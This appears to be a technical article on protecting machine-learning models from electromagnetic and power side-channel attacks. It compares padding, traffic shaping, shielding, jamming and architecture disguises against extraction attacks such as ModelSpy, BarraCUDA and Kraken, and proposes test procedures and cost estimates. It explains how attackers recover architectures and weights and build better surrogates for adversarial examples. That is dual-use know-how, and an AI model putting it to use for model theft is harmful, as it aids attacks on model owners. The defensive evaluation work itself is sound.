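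Traffic shaping is the most promising of these against ModelSpy, which relies mainly on memory activity. Keeping that activity constant should remove the strongest part of the pattern, although the GPU's arithmetic could still leave a weaker pattern.

Fake requests would also have to use as much energy as real ones. Memory chips store data in rows, and opening a new row takes more energy than reading from one that is already open. If fake requests kept returning to an open row, the emissions would change while the number of bytes per second stayed constant, and a test that only counts bytes would not detect the change.

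Oblivious memory could make many layers look alike as a side effect, because ten times the traffic would push them to the limit of the memory's bandwidth. An owner who could accept that slowdown would do better to use a shaper, which is designed to keep the traffic constant and adds far less overhead.

### Padding the run time

Run time needs its own protection. The simplest method is to pad every layer to the length of the longest one:

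padded time = number of layers × time of the longest layer

If every layer took as long as the longest one, the network with layers of 1, 2, 2 and 5 milliseconds would take 4 × 5 = 20 milliseconds instead of 10. The attacker may still be able to count four layers if there is any visible break between them.

A better method is to divide the work into equal slots that do not line up with the layers. With slots of 1 millisecond, this network needs ten. The owner then adds dummy slots to bring the total to a standard size, such as 16, so the run takes 16 milliseconds. If every slot draws the same power and produces the same memory traffic, the attacker learns only that the network belongs to the 16-slot class.

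The choice of size classes determines how much information leaks and how much time the padding adds. If the allowed sizes are powers of two from 1 to 1,024 slots, there are 11 classes, so the total run time reveals at most log₂(11), or about 3.5 bits. Padding makes a network that needs nine slots take 78 per cent longer, but adds no time to one that needs 16. If the allowed sizes are instead multiples of four, a ten-slot network is padded to only 12 slots and takes 20 per cent longer. However, this creates 256 classes up to the same maximum, so the run time can reveal up to eight bits.

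SESAME uses a simple version of this idea to hide the total run time. Its scheduler allocates time in fixed increments that the model's owner chooses. The increment should be the same for every network the owner wants to protect, since a distinctive increment could identify a network.

Padding should add less overhead to transformers than to most convolutional networks, because transformers repeat nearly the same block. Padding a model from 32 blocks to 40 would add about 25 per cent to the run time. This would hide the exact number of blocks, but the steps inside each block would still need equal slots to hide them. The owner of a language model would also have to pad the length of its answers, or an attacker could count the tokens.

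### Why equal slots are hard on a GPU

Layers differ in how much arithmetic they do for each byte they fetch. A linear layer processing one input at a time performs one operation per byte, while NVIDIA's V100 needs about 139 operations per byte to keep both its arithmetic units and its memory fully busy. To make a slot of this layer look like one that keeps the whole chip busy, the GPU would have to add about 138 dummy operations per byte.

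A convolution with heavy arithmetic needs dummy memory reads. These compete with the real reads for cache and bandwidth, so they can slow the convolution down. Running arithmetic and memory at full capacity together may also push the GPU over its power limit. The GPU would then lower its clock speed, and every slot would take longer.

A programmer also has limited control over a GPU's timing. The chip controls when each block of a calculation starts, adjusts its clock based on its power and temperature, and briefly pauses between kernels. Kernels rarely finish exactly at the end of a slot. Dummy work on zeros would draw less power than real work. An accelerator with a simple, fixed schedule is much better suited to equal slots.

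The slots do not have to match perfectly if the attacker is distant. A difference lasting a few microseconds mostly averages out within one of ModelSpy's 0.1-millisecond readings, though a near-field probe could still detect it.

Remaining differences act like a leak through imperfect shielding, and an attacker can detect them by averaging measurements. Reducing the amplitude of the variation between slots to 10 per cent of the original gives 20 decibels of protection, and reducing it to 1 per cent gives 40. This protection adds to that of an enclosure, so an owner could reach 40 decibels by combining 20 from each instead of trying to make the slots almost identical.

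### Power smoothing in AI servers

Some new AI servers already even out part of their power use to protect the electricity grid. When thousands of GPUs train one model, they start and stop work together, so their combined power use can swing sharply. NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 racks smooth these swings by storing energy in their power supplies, limiting how quickly a GPU's power can rise, and keeping GPUs busy for a short time after their work stops.

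The ModelSpy experiments used only consumer cards, so they do not show how server power smoothing affects architecture theft. Mohammadi and colleagues' survey lists analogue power filters as a defence but does not discuss server power smoothing. The likely effect of smoothing depends on where the attacker takes the measurement.

An attacker measuring the mains cable would probably see less, because a power supply can smooth the 100-watt, one-millisecond rise that is too large for on-chip capacitors. At 50 volts, with the same permitted dip of 5 per cent, this takes an ordinary capacitor of about 820 microfarads. A supply built to smooth much longer swings could also blur the pattern of individual layers.

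The stored energy would protect much less against an antenna or a magnetic sensor near the GPU. It evens out the current entering the power supply, but the GPU on the other side still draws more for some layers than for others, and its memory traffic would not change. Keeping the GPU busy after its work stops could hide the end of an inference, but this feature responds to a drop in the GPU's overall load and would probably not fill the brief dips between layers. An owner worried about ModelSpy would still need shielding or constant memory traffic.

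## How much a stolen architecture is worth to an attacker

Shielding, disguises and constant memory traffic all cost money or reduce speed, so an owner has to decide how much to protect the architecture. Researchers who build attacks usually give three reasons to protect it. A rival could copy a design that a company may have spent heavily to find. An attacker can also use the design to prepare better adversarial examples, and needs it to extract the weights.

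Sceptics reply that many products run published designs such as ResNet, and that a reasonable guess at the architecture works nearly as well as knowing it. Qaiss and colleagues assume that the attacker already has the architecture, because architectures are "often publicly known or easily inferred".

Both sides can be right about different networks. The useful comparison is

value of the theft = result with the stolen architecture − result with the best free alternative

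and the size of that difference depends heavily on which alternative a researcher picks.

### Adversarial examples from a stolen design

To prepare an adversarial example, the attacker calculates how the surrogate's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method, then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction increases the error:

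altered image = image + ε × sign(gradient of the error)

An image altered to fool one network often fools others trained on similar data, because the networks have learned to rely on similar patterns. Networks with similar layers tend to share more of these patterns, so a stolen architecture should help an attacker.

Xiao and colleagues tested this on five victims with ε at 0.03, which is about eight of the 255 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. One victim was a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates them much as a language model relates words. The table gives the share of altered images that fooled each victim, first for CIFAR-10 and then for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

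| Victim | ModelSpy's reconstruction | Exact architecture | Best of the other four networks | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.44 / 0.53 | 0.47 / 0.52 | 0.17 / 0.27 | 0.17 / 0.27 |
| VGG | 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.49 | 0.40 / 0.48 | 0.31 / 0.39 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.64 / 0.74 | 0.68 / 0.74 | 0.60 / 0.68 | 0.42 / 0.52 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.56 / 0.66 | 0.58 / 0.67 | 0.56 / 0.63 | 0.41 / 0.47 |
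| Vision transformer | 0.59 / 0.53 | 0.59 / 0.56 | 0.20 / 0.38 | 0.24 / 0.31 |

The reconstructions did almost as well as the exact architectures. Xiao and colleagues report that the reconstructions outperformed the ensemble by an average of 22.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 19.8 on CIFAR-100.

However, the ensemble in these results is a weak alternative, because its figures appear to be the success rates of an attacker who picks one of the five surrogate networks at random. Each one matches the average success rate of the five individual surrogates, with the third decimal place dropped. An ensemble attack normally looks for one change that fools several networks at once, which often works better on an unfamiliar victim than a change designed for one network.

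The average gain falls to about 16 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 on CIFAR-100 when the comparison is with the best of the other four networks. Most of that gain comes from AlexNet and the vision transformer. On CIFAR-10, knowing that the victim is a transformer raises the success rate from 0.20 to 0.59, while an attacker who mistakes a ResNet-101 for a ResNet-34 does no worse. Gaps of three or four points could also be due to chance, since two copies of the same network trained from different starting weights also give different results.

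All five victims use published designs, which further weakens the case for theft. The best surrogate for each victim was the one with the same architecture. Without an antenna, an attacker could train all five designs, try a few dozen altered images from each on the victim, and keep the surrogate that worked best. On these results, that attacker would average 56 per cent on CIFAR-10, about two points more than with ModelSpy.

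The antenna is more useful when trial attacks are risky. At a face-recognition gate, each failed attempt might alert a guard, so an attacker would want to know in advance which family of network the gate uses. The antenna could also matter more against a private design unlike any public one, but the experiment did not include such a design.

### A public network that worked better

Ahmadi and colleagues ran a similar test with NeuroUnlock, their attack on disguised networks. They trained the surrogates on a victim VGG-11's outputs for CIFAR-10 images.

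| Network used to prepare the adversarial examples | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The victim itself, with its weights | 98% |
| Public ResNet-34 | 88% |
| Architecture recovered from NeurObfuscator's disguise | 75% |
| Public Inception-V3 | 48% |
| Architecture recovered from ReDLock's disguise | 40% |
| Public GoogleNet | 14% |
| Disguised architecture, from either tool | 0.3% |

The rise from 0.3 to 75 per cent is weaker evidence that the architecture matters than it looks, because the network disguised by NeurObfuscator never learned to do better than chance. Its gradients were therefore a poor guide to any working classifier. The public networks, which averaged 50 per cent, are a more useful comparison. The recovered architecture scored 25 points above that average, close to ModelSpy's gain over a random pick, but 13 points below the public ResNet-34.

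ResNet-34 may have been the better surrogate because it learned the task better. The recovered VGG-11 was less than 70 per cent accurate, and poor training can outweigh the benefit of having the right architecture. The result shows that a closer architecture does not always give a better attack. In the ModelSpy experiment, however, the reconstruction was a better surrogate for VGG than ResNet-34 on both datasets.

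### From small images to current systems

These experiments are good evidence that a network's family can matter when someone attacks a small image classifier, but the percentages can't be assumed to hold for a car's vision system. A car processes much larger images from changing angles and has to locate objects as well as name them. Its maker may also have trained the network on private photographs, in which case even a surrogate with the right architecture would learn different patterns.

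These tests are even less representative of attacks on large language models. An attacker can train a CIFAR-10 surrogate cheaply on one GPU, but one who steals a language model's architecture must still train it before using it as a surrogate. In their Kraken paper, Horvath and colleagues put the cost of training a neural network at up to tens of millions of dollars. Attackers who want a chatbot to break its rules can instead develop prompts on a free open model and try them on the closed one. Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Ahmadi and colleagues tested whether knowing the closed model's layer count would help.

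Xiao and colleagues describe two other uses for a stolen architecture. A hospital employee could build a better surrogate of a diagnostic model and use it to work out whether a patient's records were in the training data (a membership inference attack). An insider at a start-up could train a surrogate on a product's answers to copy its behaviour more accurately. Both uses are plausible, but the paper's case study tested only adversarial examples.

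### The step from architecture to weights

Attackers need the architecture before they can steal the weights, so hiding it may protect the weights too, if learning the architecture is the hard part of the theft.

Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, extracted weights from two of NVIDIA's small Jetson computers. A GPU cannot calculate a whole convolution at once, so it builds up a running total:

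new total = old total + weight × input

An attacker who knows the previous running total and the input can test guesses at a weight against many recordings, as Batina and colleagues did with microcontrollers.

The attacker has to open the device, place a probe where the chip leaks, and practise on an identical board. On the Jetson Nano, recording took ten days and aligning the traces took one or two more. On the newer Orin Nano, where the weights were 8-bit integers, each step took one day. Extracting a weight from the aligned traces then took five or six minutes. At six minutes per weight, extracting the 11 million weights of a ResNet-18 would take one machine about 125 years, or 1,000 machines working in parallel about 46 days.

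Keeping the architecture secret would do little to stop this attacker, because someone who can hold a probe over the chip for ten days can also use it to record the layers. Disguising the network doesn't help either, since a copy of the disguised network, weights included, works as well as the original.

### Why trained networks are harder to copy

The BarraCUDA results also make weight extraction look easier than it is. Three of the five BarraCUDA researchers worked with Qaiss on the later, more sceptical study, which examined two features of the original experiment. The target network had random weights instead of trained ones, and the researchers extracted each new weight using the true values of earlier ones, where a real attacker would have only their own guesses.

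Qaiss and colleagues simulated the attack with 12.24 million traces and adjusted the noise until the results resembled BarraCUDA's. They then made the target more realistic. The table gives the share of weights recovered exactly.

| Simulated target | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, with earlier weights supplied | 85.76% | 76.39% |
| Trained network, with the attacker's own earlier guesses | 33.9% | 1.74% |

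A weight counts as a failure here even if only its last digit is wrong, so the copy could be somewhat better than the figures suggest. But noise is still a serious obstacle, even to making an approximate copy. In simulations of an eight-layer network, 200,000 traces were enough at a noise level of 4, and 400,000 were enough at a level of 8. At a level of 16, even 800,000 were too few. Qaiss and colleagues estimate BarraCUDA's real noise level at 850.

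Without noise, even approximate copies are useful to an attacker. A copy of the eight-layer network made from 5,000 traces produced adversarial examples as effective as those made with the original. Keeping only the recovered layers and retraining the rest took less training data than training a surrogate from scratch, and the resulting adversarial examples fooled the victim more often. Recovered weights can therefore improve an attack beyond what the architecture alone allows, if the attacker can get a clean enough signal.

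This is strong evidence that BarraCUDA's method can't extract a whole trained network, but it doesn't rule out other methods. The simulations used weights with fractions, and whole-number weights may be easier to extract because they avoid some rounding problems. Qaiss and colleagues describe an attack by Coqueret and colleagues that uses electromagnetic measurements only to learn whether each ReLU is on or off, then calculates the weights from the network's outputs.

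### Parallel multipliers

A fast chip multiplies many weights at once, which makes each one harder to isolate. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (Brosch, Probst and colleagues, 2026) models a row of multipliers that receive the same input but hold different weights. An attacker who measures the whole chip and targets one multiplier has to treat the power drawn by the others as noise.

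If N multipliers varied independently and equally, the signal-to-noise ratio for one of them would be

SNR = 1 ÷ (N − 1)

With 16 multipliers, the ratio is 1/15, or about −12 decibels. It is also close to zero in the simulations, which account for the shared input, once more than 16 multipliers run together. Averaging over repeated runs of the same input does not help, because the other multipliers also repeat the same computations, so the attacker has to vary the inputs.

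A low ratio slows the attack but does not prevent it. Under the same simple assumption, the number of traces needed grows roughly in proportion to N, so 1,000 multipliers would require about 1,000 times as many traces as one. A probe close to the chip can lower that number by picking up a few multipliers more strongly than the rest, but an antenna across the room cannot. Brosch and colleagues' result therefore applies especially well to far-field attacks on weights. Parallelism does not protect the architecture, which they note an attacker can still extract.

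Kraken, by Horvath and colleagues, exploited the parallelism of an Orin Nano, whose specialised matrix circuits multiplied each weight by 16 different inputs at once. One guess at the weight therefore predicted the combined effect of all 16 results, instead of leaving 15 of them as noise. The attack also combined measurements from each time the chip reused a weight. Recovering a weight took about 100,000 traces on average, where BarraCUDA had needed millions, and one weight took only about 10,000.

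The two studies are compatible because the multipliers in one share an input and those in the other share a weight. Kraken makes the first layer of a small network much easier to extract, but it doesn't solve the problems that Qaiss and colleagues found in deeper layers. Its far-field test on a language model also assumed that the attacker knew the neighbouring weights. Horvath and colleagues estimate that an attacker without that knowledge could need up to 2⁴⁴ guesses (about 18 trillion) for each weight.

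### What developers keep secret

The value of an architecture also depends on whether it is secret. Anyone who downloads an open model such as Llama gets its architecture with the weights. Developers of closed models often disclose much less. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's architecture or size.

Most large language models are variations on the transformer, so the main secrets are probably its dimensions and any changes to the standard block. Side channels are well suited to revealing dimensions. For an ordinary transformer, the number of layers and their width also give a good estimate of the total number of weights:

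weights ≈ 12 × layers × width²

GPT-3's 96 layers and width of 12,288 give an estimate of 174 billion parameters, close to the actual 175 billion. A rival who learned these two numbers about a closed model could estimate how much arithmetic each token takes and what the developer spends to answer a question. That could be useful even to a company that doesn't intend to copy the design. However, the largest models run on many GPUs at once, so it is uncertain whether an attacker could recover these numbers in practice.

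Other secrets would be harder to observe. Many recent models contain groups of alternative layers, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. An attacker with an antenna might learn how much work the active experts do but not how many others are in memory. A trace of inference also contains almost no information about the training data, the order in which the developer used it, or the tuning that followed. A competitor might value these details more than the layer count, and protecting the GPU's emissions would do little to keep them secret.

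### When a published design is still worth identifying

A company that adapts an open model has no secret architecture to lose, but an attacker may still want to know which model it chose. Once they identify it, they can download the original weights and get a far better surrogate than they could train from scratch.

Horvath and colleagues plan their far-field attack around this situation. Many developers adapt open models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a grid of 2,048 by 2,048 weights, a typical addition has 32,768 weights, less than 1 per cent of the grid's 4.2 million. The attacker would identify the open model from its architecture, download it, and then need to extract only the addition.

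Identifying a model is easier than reconstructing one, because the attacker only has to match the trace to one of a list of known designs. But different versions of a model often share an architecture, so a match may leave several candidates. The attacker might also recognise the model from the style of its answers or from the company's documentation, without recording a trace.

### Putting a price on a private design

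The commercial case for protection is strongest for a private network that clearly outperforms free ones of the same size. ModelSpy's reconstructions of four well-known image classifiers came within one percentage point of the originals' accuracy when trained on the same data with the same settings. A rival without the owner's data would gain less from a stolen architecture.

Suppose a private design runs 20 per cent faster than the best public network of equal accuracy. A rival who spends $1 million a year running the public network could save about $167,000 a year by switching to the stolen design. The saving would last only until public designs caught up, and the rival would have to pay to train the new network. If the private design were only 2 per cent faster, the saving would be about $20,000 a year, and the rival might not bother. An owner can make the same estimate by training a few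 recent public networks on its own data and comparing their speed and accuracy with the private design's.

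## How to test a defence and compare its cost

An owner who knows roughly what a private design is worth can compare that value with the cost of protecting it. The owner also needs to know how much protection the money buys, and published tests are a poor guide because each research group chose its own signal, hardware, networks and attacker. One defence may score better than another only because its test was easier.

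### Why the published scores don't rank the defences

An extractor attacking a ResNet-18 disguised by NeurObfuscator had a layer error rate (LER) of 2.44, while ModelSpy averaged 0.14 on unprotected GPUs. The two figures come from very different experiments, so they don't show that NeurObfuscator stops ModelSpy. Li and colleagues tested NeurObfuscator with traces from a profiler that replays each kernel to get accurate counts, while Xiao and colleagues tested ModelSpy with only a noisy radio signal, on undisguised networks.

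The two groups also count layers differently. In a network that runs convolution, normalisation, ReLU, pooling, convolution, normalisation, ReLU and linear, Xiao and colleagues count eight layers, while Li and colleagues label only the four main operations. One mistake therefore gives an LER of 0.125 in the first count and 0.25 in the second. The same number of edits also gives a lower LER on a deeper network. Li and colleagues give this as the reason their disguises scored higher on VGG-11 and VGG-13 than on ResNet-20 and ResNet-32.

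The choice of test networks can make an attack look stronger. *Mercury* (2023) describes an attack on NVIDIA's Deep Learning Accelerator, running on an FPGA. The attack was tested on 160 random networks of 2 to 16 layers, drawn from a list of only 23 possible layers, and every convolution had 10, 20 or 30 output channels. There were about 2,700 training traces and 200 test traces from each network, so the extractor had apparently been trained on every network in the test. ModelSpy was tested on a much harder task, reconstructing 260 architectures absent from its training data.

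Defences can benefit from a similar overlap. ReDLock keeps whichever of its 20 disguised versions has the highest LER, and some of that version's lead will be due to luck against one particular extractor. NeurObfuscator's search also uses the same kind of extractors that Li and colleagues used to score the result. A fairer test would use an extractor that was not used to choose the disguise.

Horváth and colleagues found this problem throughout research on physical attacks, which depend heavily on the platform and assume different kinds of attacker.

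### What each measure leaves out

Segmentation accuracy gives more weight to layers that run longer, so it can hide large differences in the recovered layer sequence. When Xiao and colleagues retrained the older magnetic attack on their radio recordings, it labelled 87.1 per cent of readings correctly, against 97.6 per cent for ModelSpy, but its LER was three and a half times ModelSpy's.

Segmentation accuracy also does not measure whether the extractor recovers layer sizes correctly, and size accuracy can rise while segmentation accuracy falls. With a PyTorch victim and an extractor trained on PyTorch, ModelSpy labelled 97.1 per cent of readings correctly and got 88.4 per cent of sizes right. With a TensorFlow victim and an extractor trained on both libraries, it labelled fewer readings correctly (95.0 per cent) but got more sizes right (91.5 per cent).

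The size score counts each size only as right or wrong. Extracting 65 filters instead of 64 is therefore scored the same as extracting 640, although a network with 65 filters would work almost as well as the original. The dimension error rate measures how far off an estimate is, but only for the channels of a convolution.

LER ignores layer sizes and the connections between layers. An attacker could list every layer in the right order and still not know which earlier layer a skip connection starts from. LER also doesn't measure how well the recovered network would perform, so a disguise can get a high LER with a decoy that performs better than the original.

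Some researchers instead count the architectures that remain possible after an attack. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, Cache Telepathy reduced the possibilities for VGG-16 from 5.4 × 10¹² to 16, and for ResNet-50 from 6 × 10⁴⁶ to 512. An attacker could train all 16 candidates and keep the best. A larger number doesn't necessarily mean better protection, though. If a million candidates differ only in the width of one layer, almost any of them may be good enough to use.

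### What a leakage test can detect

Engineers who evaluate encryption chips often use test vector leakage assessment (TVLA), which checks whether a signal depends on the data without trying to steal anything. The tester records one group of runs with a fixed input and another with random inputs, then compares the groups at every point in the trace:

t = (mean of A − mean of B) ÷ √(s_A² ÷ n_A + s_B² ÷ n_B)

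Here, s is the standard deviation within a group and n is the number of traces in it. A value of t above 4.5 or below −4.5 is the usual sign of a leak.

Horvath and colleagues used TVLA to position their near-field probe, and then to look for far-field leaks from an RTX 4090. With 50,000 traces, they found strong input-dependent leakage throughout the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B. With 300,000 traces, they could tell whether a single weight was fixed or random. They describe weight theft at that range as impractical, so a positive TVLA result shows only that some information escapes.

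A negative result is also limited evidence, because a small leak may only show up with more traces: t grows with the square root of their number. Suppose the means of two groups differ by a tenth of their standard deviation. With 1,000 traces in each group, t is about 2.2, too low to detect the leak. With 10,000 in each, t is about 7.1 and the leak is clear. A tester should therefore record at least as many traces as a patient attacker could.

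Long traces can also produce false alarms. When there is no leak, t falls outside ±4.5 at about seven points in a million. A 0.12-second recording at ModelSpy's original rate of 8 million samples a second has 960,000 points, so about six or seven would cross that threshold by chance. After ModelSpy reduces the recording to 1,200 readings, the chance of any false alarm is below 1 per cent.

The standard test can't show whether an architecture is safe, because it compares runs of the same network. A chip whose power use never depended on the data would pass, even if every layer were visible in its power trace. A defender can adapt the test by recording two different networks in random order and comparing the recordings. This suits defences that try to make all networks look alike, since any reliable difference means the defence has failed. It doesn't suit defences that disguise the architecture,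 because two disguised networks are expected to differ. The test for those is whether an attacker can work out the original architectures.

### A full test against ModelSpy

The procedure below is a proposal that combines steps from published experiments. No one appears to have carried out all of it on any defence.

1. Reproduce the attack on an unprotected GPU.
2. Turn on the defence and measure what it costs.
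3. Run the original extractor on the defended recordings.
4. Retrain the extractor on defended recordings.
5. Give the attacker averaged recordings, several antennas and the defence's source code.
6. Repeat at several distances and on several GPUs.
7. Train the recovered network, then measure its accuracy and its value as a surrogate.

A tester can start with the labelled recordings and script that Xiao and colleagues published. The script recalculates their main results for layer types, layer sequences, sizes, distance and walls, which they estimate takes 20 minutes of work and 1.5 hours on a GPU. Running it checks the software but not the tester's radio, so the tester should also record an unprotected GPU from one metre and get close to the published accuracy. Otherwise, the attack's failure against a protected GPU is not evidence that the defence works.

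When measuring the cost, the tester should record run time, energy use and clock speed, and check that the network's outputs are unchanged. Clock speed matters because extra work can change it. Horvath and colleagues found that their GPU's core clock rose from 2,565 to 2,865 MHz when they increased the batch size from 32 to 128. The leak was visible at the lower speed but negligible at the higher one. The tester should therefore search the spectrum again after turning on the defence.

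### Giving the attacker a fair chance

Running the original extractor shows how much the defence disrupts an attacker who doesn't know about it, and retraining the extractor shows how much of that disruption remains once the attacker adapts. ModelSpy's training had two stages: 400,000 updates on memory traces, then 2,000 on radio recordings. An attacker facing a jammer could keep the first stage and repeat only the second, since jamming doesn't change the GPU's memory traffic. Disguises and dummy work do change it, so the tester should repeat both stages for those defences.

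For a disguised network, the tester should train extractors on two kinds of labels. One extractor learns to name the layers that the GPU actually runs, and a translator like NeuroUnlock then turns them into the original network. The other learns to predict the original network directly from the recording. The tester should judge the defence by whichever attack works better. If the defence makes random choices, the training examples should use different choices from the victim's, and no test network should appear in the training set.

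The tester should run the attack with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 recordings of the same network. The ModelSpy dataset has ten recordings of each test network on each GPU, but their input and batch sizes vary, so they may not line up for averaging. The tester will probably need to make new recordings with fixed settings.

Extra antennas are most useful against jamming. Suppose the first antenna receives the GPU's signal s plus jamming j, and the second receives them in different proportions:

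x₁ = s + j
x₂ = a × s + b × j

Multiplying the first recording by b and subtracting the second removes the jamming:

b × x₁ − x₂ = (b − a) × s

This calculation ignores differences in arrival time, which a real attacker would have to correct for. It also shows why a jammer should sit as close as possible to the GPU. When it does, both antennas receive the two signals in nearly the same proportions, so a and b are almost equal, and subtracting the jammer's signal removes the GPU's signal too.

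Different defences can be compared by expressing their effects in terms of distance. If a protected GPU at one metre is as hard to read as an unprotected one at five, the defence is equivalent to about 14 decibels of shielding, because 20 × log₁₀(5) is 14. In the ModelSpy experiments, a Wi-Fi router one metre from the computer had roughly this effect. A retrained attacker might reduce the 14-decibel figure considerably. The tests should also include a second copy of the same card and a card from another generation, since an attacker may not have the victim's exact hardware.

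Xiao and colleagues used 100 networks for each condition, which is a reasonable minimum. The tester should report the worst result as well as the average, because an owner usually has one particular network to protect.

Finally, the tester should train the recovered network several times and compare it with the original and with the best public network of similar speed. The tester should then compare all three as surrogates for preparing adversarial examples. The defence works if the retrained attacker gains nothing over someone who downloads a public design.

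### What ModelSpy's developers tested

Xiao and colleagues propose jamming and dummy inferences as countermeasures, but they didn't put either through all of these steps. The Wi-Fi experiment covers only the third step for jamming, and they didn't test dummy inferences. They don't discuss shielding. Horvath and colleagues say that metal shielding would solve the far-field leak without masking or shuffling, but they didn't measure its effect.

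No published study seems to have tested a disguise on far-field signals either. NNReArch came closest, measuring disguised layers with a near-field probe, but it didn't try to extract them.

The code for NeurObfuscator is public, as are the code and datasets for NeuroUnlock and ReDLock, but researchers lack a common set of radio recordings from protected GPUs. A defender could add noise to the published ModelSpy recordings to get a rough idea of how well jamming would work. Testing a disguise requires new recordings because a disguise changes the GPU's activity.

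### Comparing the defences

Mohammadi and colleagues compare defences in their survey, but they mostly describe costs with arrows and words such as "moderate". They also list dummy operations as a defence against cache, timing and context-switching attacks but not against electromagnetic attacks, although Xiao and colleagues propose them for that purpose. The table below gives measured figures where they exist.

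| Defence | Signals covered | Best measured effect | Strongest attacker tested | Cost | Works on existing devices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shielded enclosure with power filters | Radio and fast signals on the power cable | About 100 dB less radio signal; effect on extraction untested | Untested | No slowdown; estimated $35,000–$150,000 for eight racks with weaker shielding | Yes, if there is room |
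| Radio jamming | Radio | Correct labels fell from 97.1% to 88.4% | ModelSpy, not retrained | No slowdown; needs a transmitter and is often illegal | Yes |
| Dummy work on the GPU | Magnetic field; radio untested | Hid the network at 45–50% background load | Magnetic attack, not retrained | Up to twice the run time on a busy GPU | Yes |
| NeurObfuscator | Timing, memory and cache; radio untested | LER of about 3 on ResNet-18 | NeuroUnlock, trained on its disguises (LER 0.20–0.31) | 2–37% slower | Yes |
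| ReDLock | Timing, memory and cache; radio untested | LER of 0.74 | NeuroUnlock, trained on its disguises (LER 0.60–0.64) | Twice the run time | Yes |
| *ObfuNAS* | Untested on traces | Decoy 2.6 points less accurate than the original | Perfect extraction, but no attempt to repair the decoy | 14% more computation | Yes |
| NNReArch | Near-field emissions | 2.7 times as many possible architectures | Untested | Convolutions 3–15% slower | Only if software controls the chip's schedule |
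| DNN-Alias | Timing and memory; radio untested | Average LER of 1.8 | NeuroUnlock, apparently not retrained (LER 0.9) | About 40% slower | Yes |
| SESAME's traffic shaper | Amount of memory traffic; radio untested | About 9,000 false layer boundaries for each real one in VGG-16 | Attacker who knew how long every possible layer takes | 14.6% slower | No |
| NeuroPlug | Memory traffic and its timing; radio untested | Attacker's nine best guesses did no better than random networks | Attacker searching with a statistical model, in simulation | Less than half the speed of a chip that only compresses data | No |

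An effect and a cost in the same row don't always come from the same experiment. For example, Ahmadi and colleagues cite NeurObfuscator's LER of about 3 with a 5 per cent slowdown, but they measured weaker protection and a 37 per cent slowdown in their own tests on smaller networks.

The column on attackers is the best guide to how far to trust a result. NeurObfuscator has the highest LER in the table, but its LER also fell the most once an attacker trained on its disguises. DNN-Alias's LER might fall in the same way. ReDLock's lower LER is more credible because it changed little after that training, although doubling the run time is a large slowdown to accept for it.

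### How defences combine

The decibel reductions from two defences add up only if both weaken the signal along the same path. If an enclosure weakens the radio signal by 60 decibels but an unfiltered power cable still carries the layer pattern, an attacker will use the cable.

Shielding and dummy work combine less well, because the enclosure also weakens the dummy signal. Let S be the power of the real signal outside an unshielded machine, D the power of the dummy signal and N the background noise. If shielding divides power by A, the attacker's signal-to-noise ratio is

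SNR = (S ÷ A) ÷ (D ÷ A + N) = S ÷ (D + A × N)

The table uses S = 100, N = 1 and dummy work as strong as the real signal. The second attacker is ten times closer, which makes S and D 100 times larger.

| Defence | SNR for a distant attacker | SNR for an attacker ten times closer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 dB | 40 dB |
| 20 dB of shielding | 0 dB | 20 dB |
| Dummy work | 0 dB | 0 dB |
| Both | −3 dB | 0 dB |

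When the attacker is far away, using both shielding and dummy work gains only 3 decibels over using one. The dummy work is more useful against someone who gets close enough to overcome the shielding. A jammer outside the enclosure would add its full effect to that of the shielding, but it would also interfere with other radios nearby.

Disguising a network's architecture can still protect it if shielding fails, for example when someone leaves the cabinet door open. Testers should evaluate the two defences together, because noise and distance can hide short false layers while leaving the real pattern visible.

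### Choosing for a data centre

Suppose a company runs a private model on eight racks that cost $4 million each, or $32 million in total. MIRI estimates that its full set of physical defences would cost at most $150,000. A disguise that slows the model by 2 per cent takes up computing capacity worth about $640,000, and one that slows it by 37 per cent would require nearly $12 million of extra racks to maintain the same service. Shielding is therefore the better first choice, even if it costs several times MIRI's estimate.

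How much shielding the company needs depends on how long an attacker can record. A device hidden in the room for an hour could make 360,000 recordings if the model runs 100 times a second. With perfect averaging and 10 decibels of extra antenna gain, it would have a range of 36 metres through 50 decibels of shielding, and the company would need about 81 decibels to cut that to one metre. In practice, such weak recordings would be very hard to line up. Searching the room for hidden equipment is cheaper than adding another 31 decibels of shielding.

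Shielding doesn't stop attacks by other customers' programs, so the company should not share its GPUs. If it has to share processors, it can divide the cache between customers, which Mohammadi and colleagues say uses more memory and reduces performance. It can also monitor cache misses and similar counts for signs of an attack, but this won't detect an attacker using an antenna.

The company should test one unshielded rack before buying eight enclosures. ModelSpy has only worked on single consumer cards, and the racks' emissions may already be too hard to read without shielding.

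### Choosing for a roadside device

Suppose a city puts cameras on lamp posts, each with a small GPU that processes ten images a second. The network takes 60 milliseconds per image and must finish within 100. It would still meet that limit with NeurObfuscator at its slowest measured setting (82 milliseconds) or with DNN-Alias (84), but not with ReDLock (120).

A metal cover over the chips should be the first defence. An attacker driving past at 50 km/h is within six metres of the device for less than a second, long enough to record about nine inferences. Averaging them perfectly would improve the signal-to-noise ratio by 9.5 decibels, so a cover that removes 20 decibels would still reduce ModelSpy's range from six metres to about 1.8, closer than most passing cars would come.

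An attacker in a parked car is a bigger problem because they could record 36,000 inferences in an hour. Perfect averaging would then improve the signal-to-noise ratio by 46 decibels, more than twice what the cover removes. A disguise is useful here because averaging doesn't weaken it. But the city should pay for one only if it still works against a retrained extractor in tests on radio recordings, which no disguise has yet been shown to do.

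Dummy work could fill the 40 milliseconds left unused in the 100 available for each image. If it makes the GPU draw an extra 30 watts, the average increase is 12 watts, or about 105 kilowatt-hours a year. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs roughly $16 a year per camera, or $16,000 for a thousand cameras. The dummy work has to run at the same time as the network to hide the real layers, so an image could take the full 100 milliseconds, leaving no margin for a delay.

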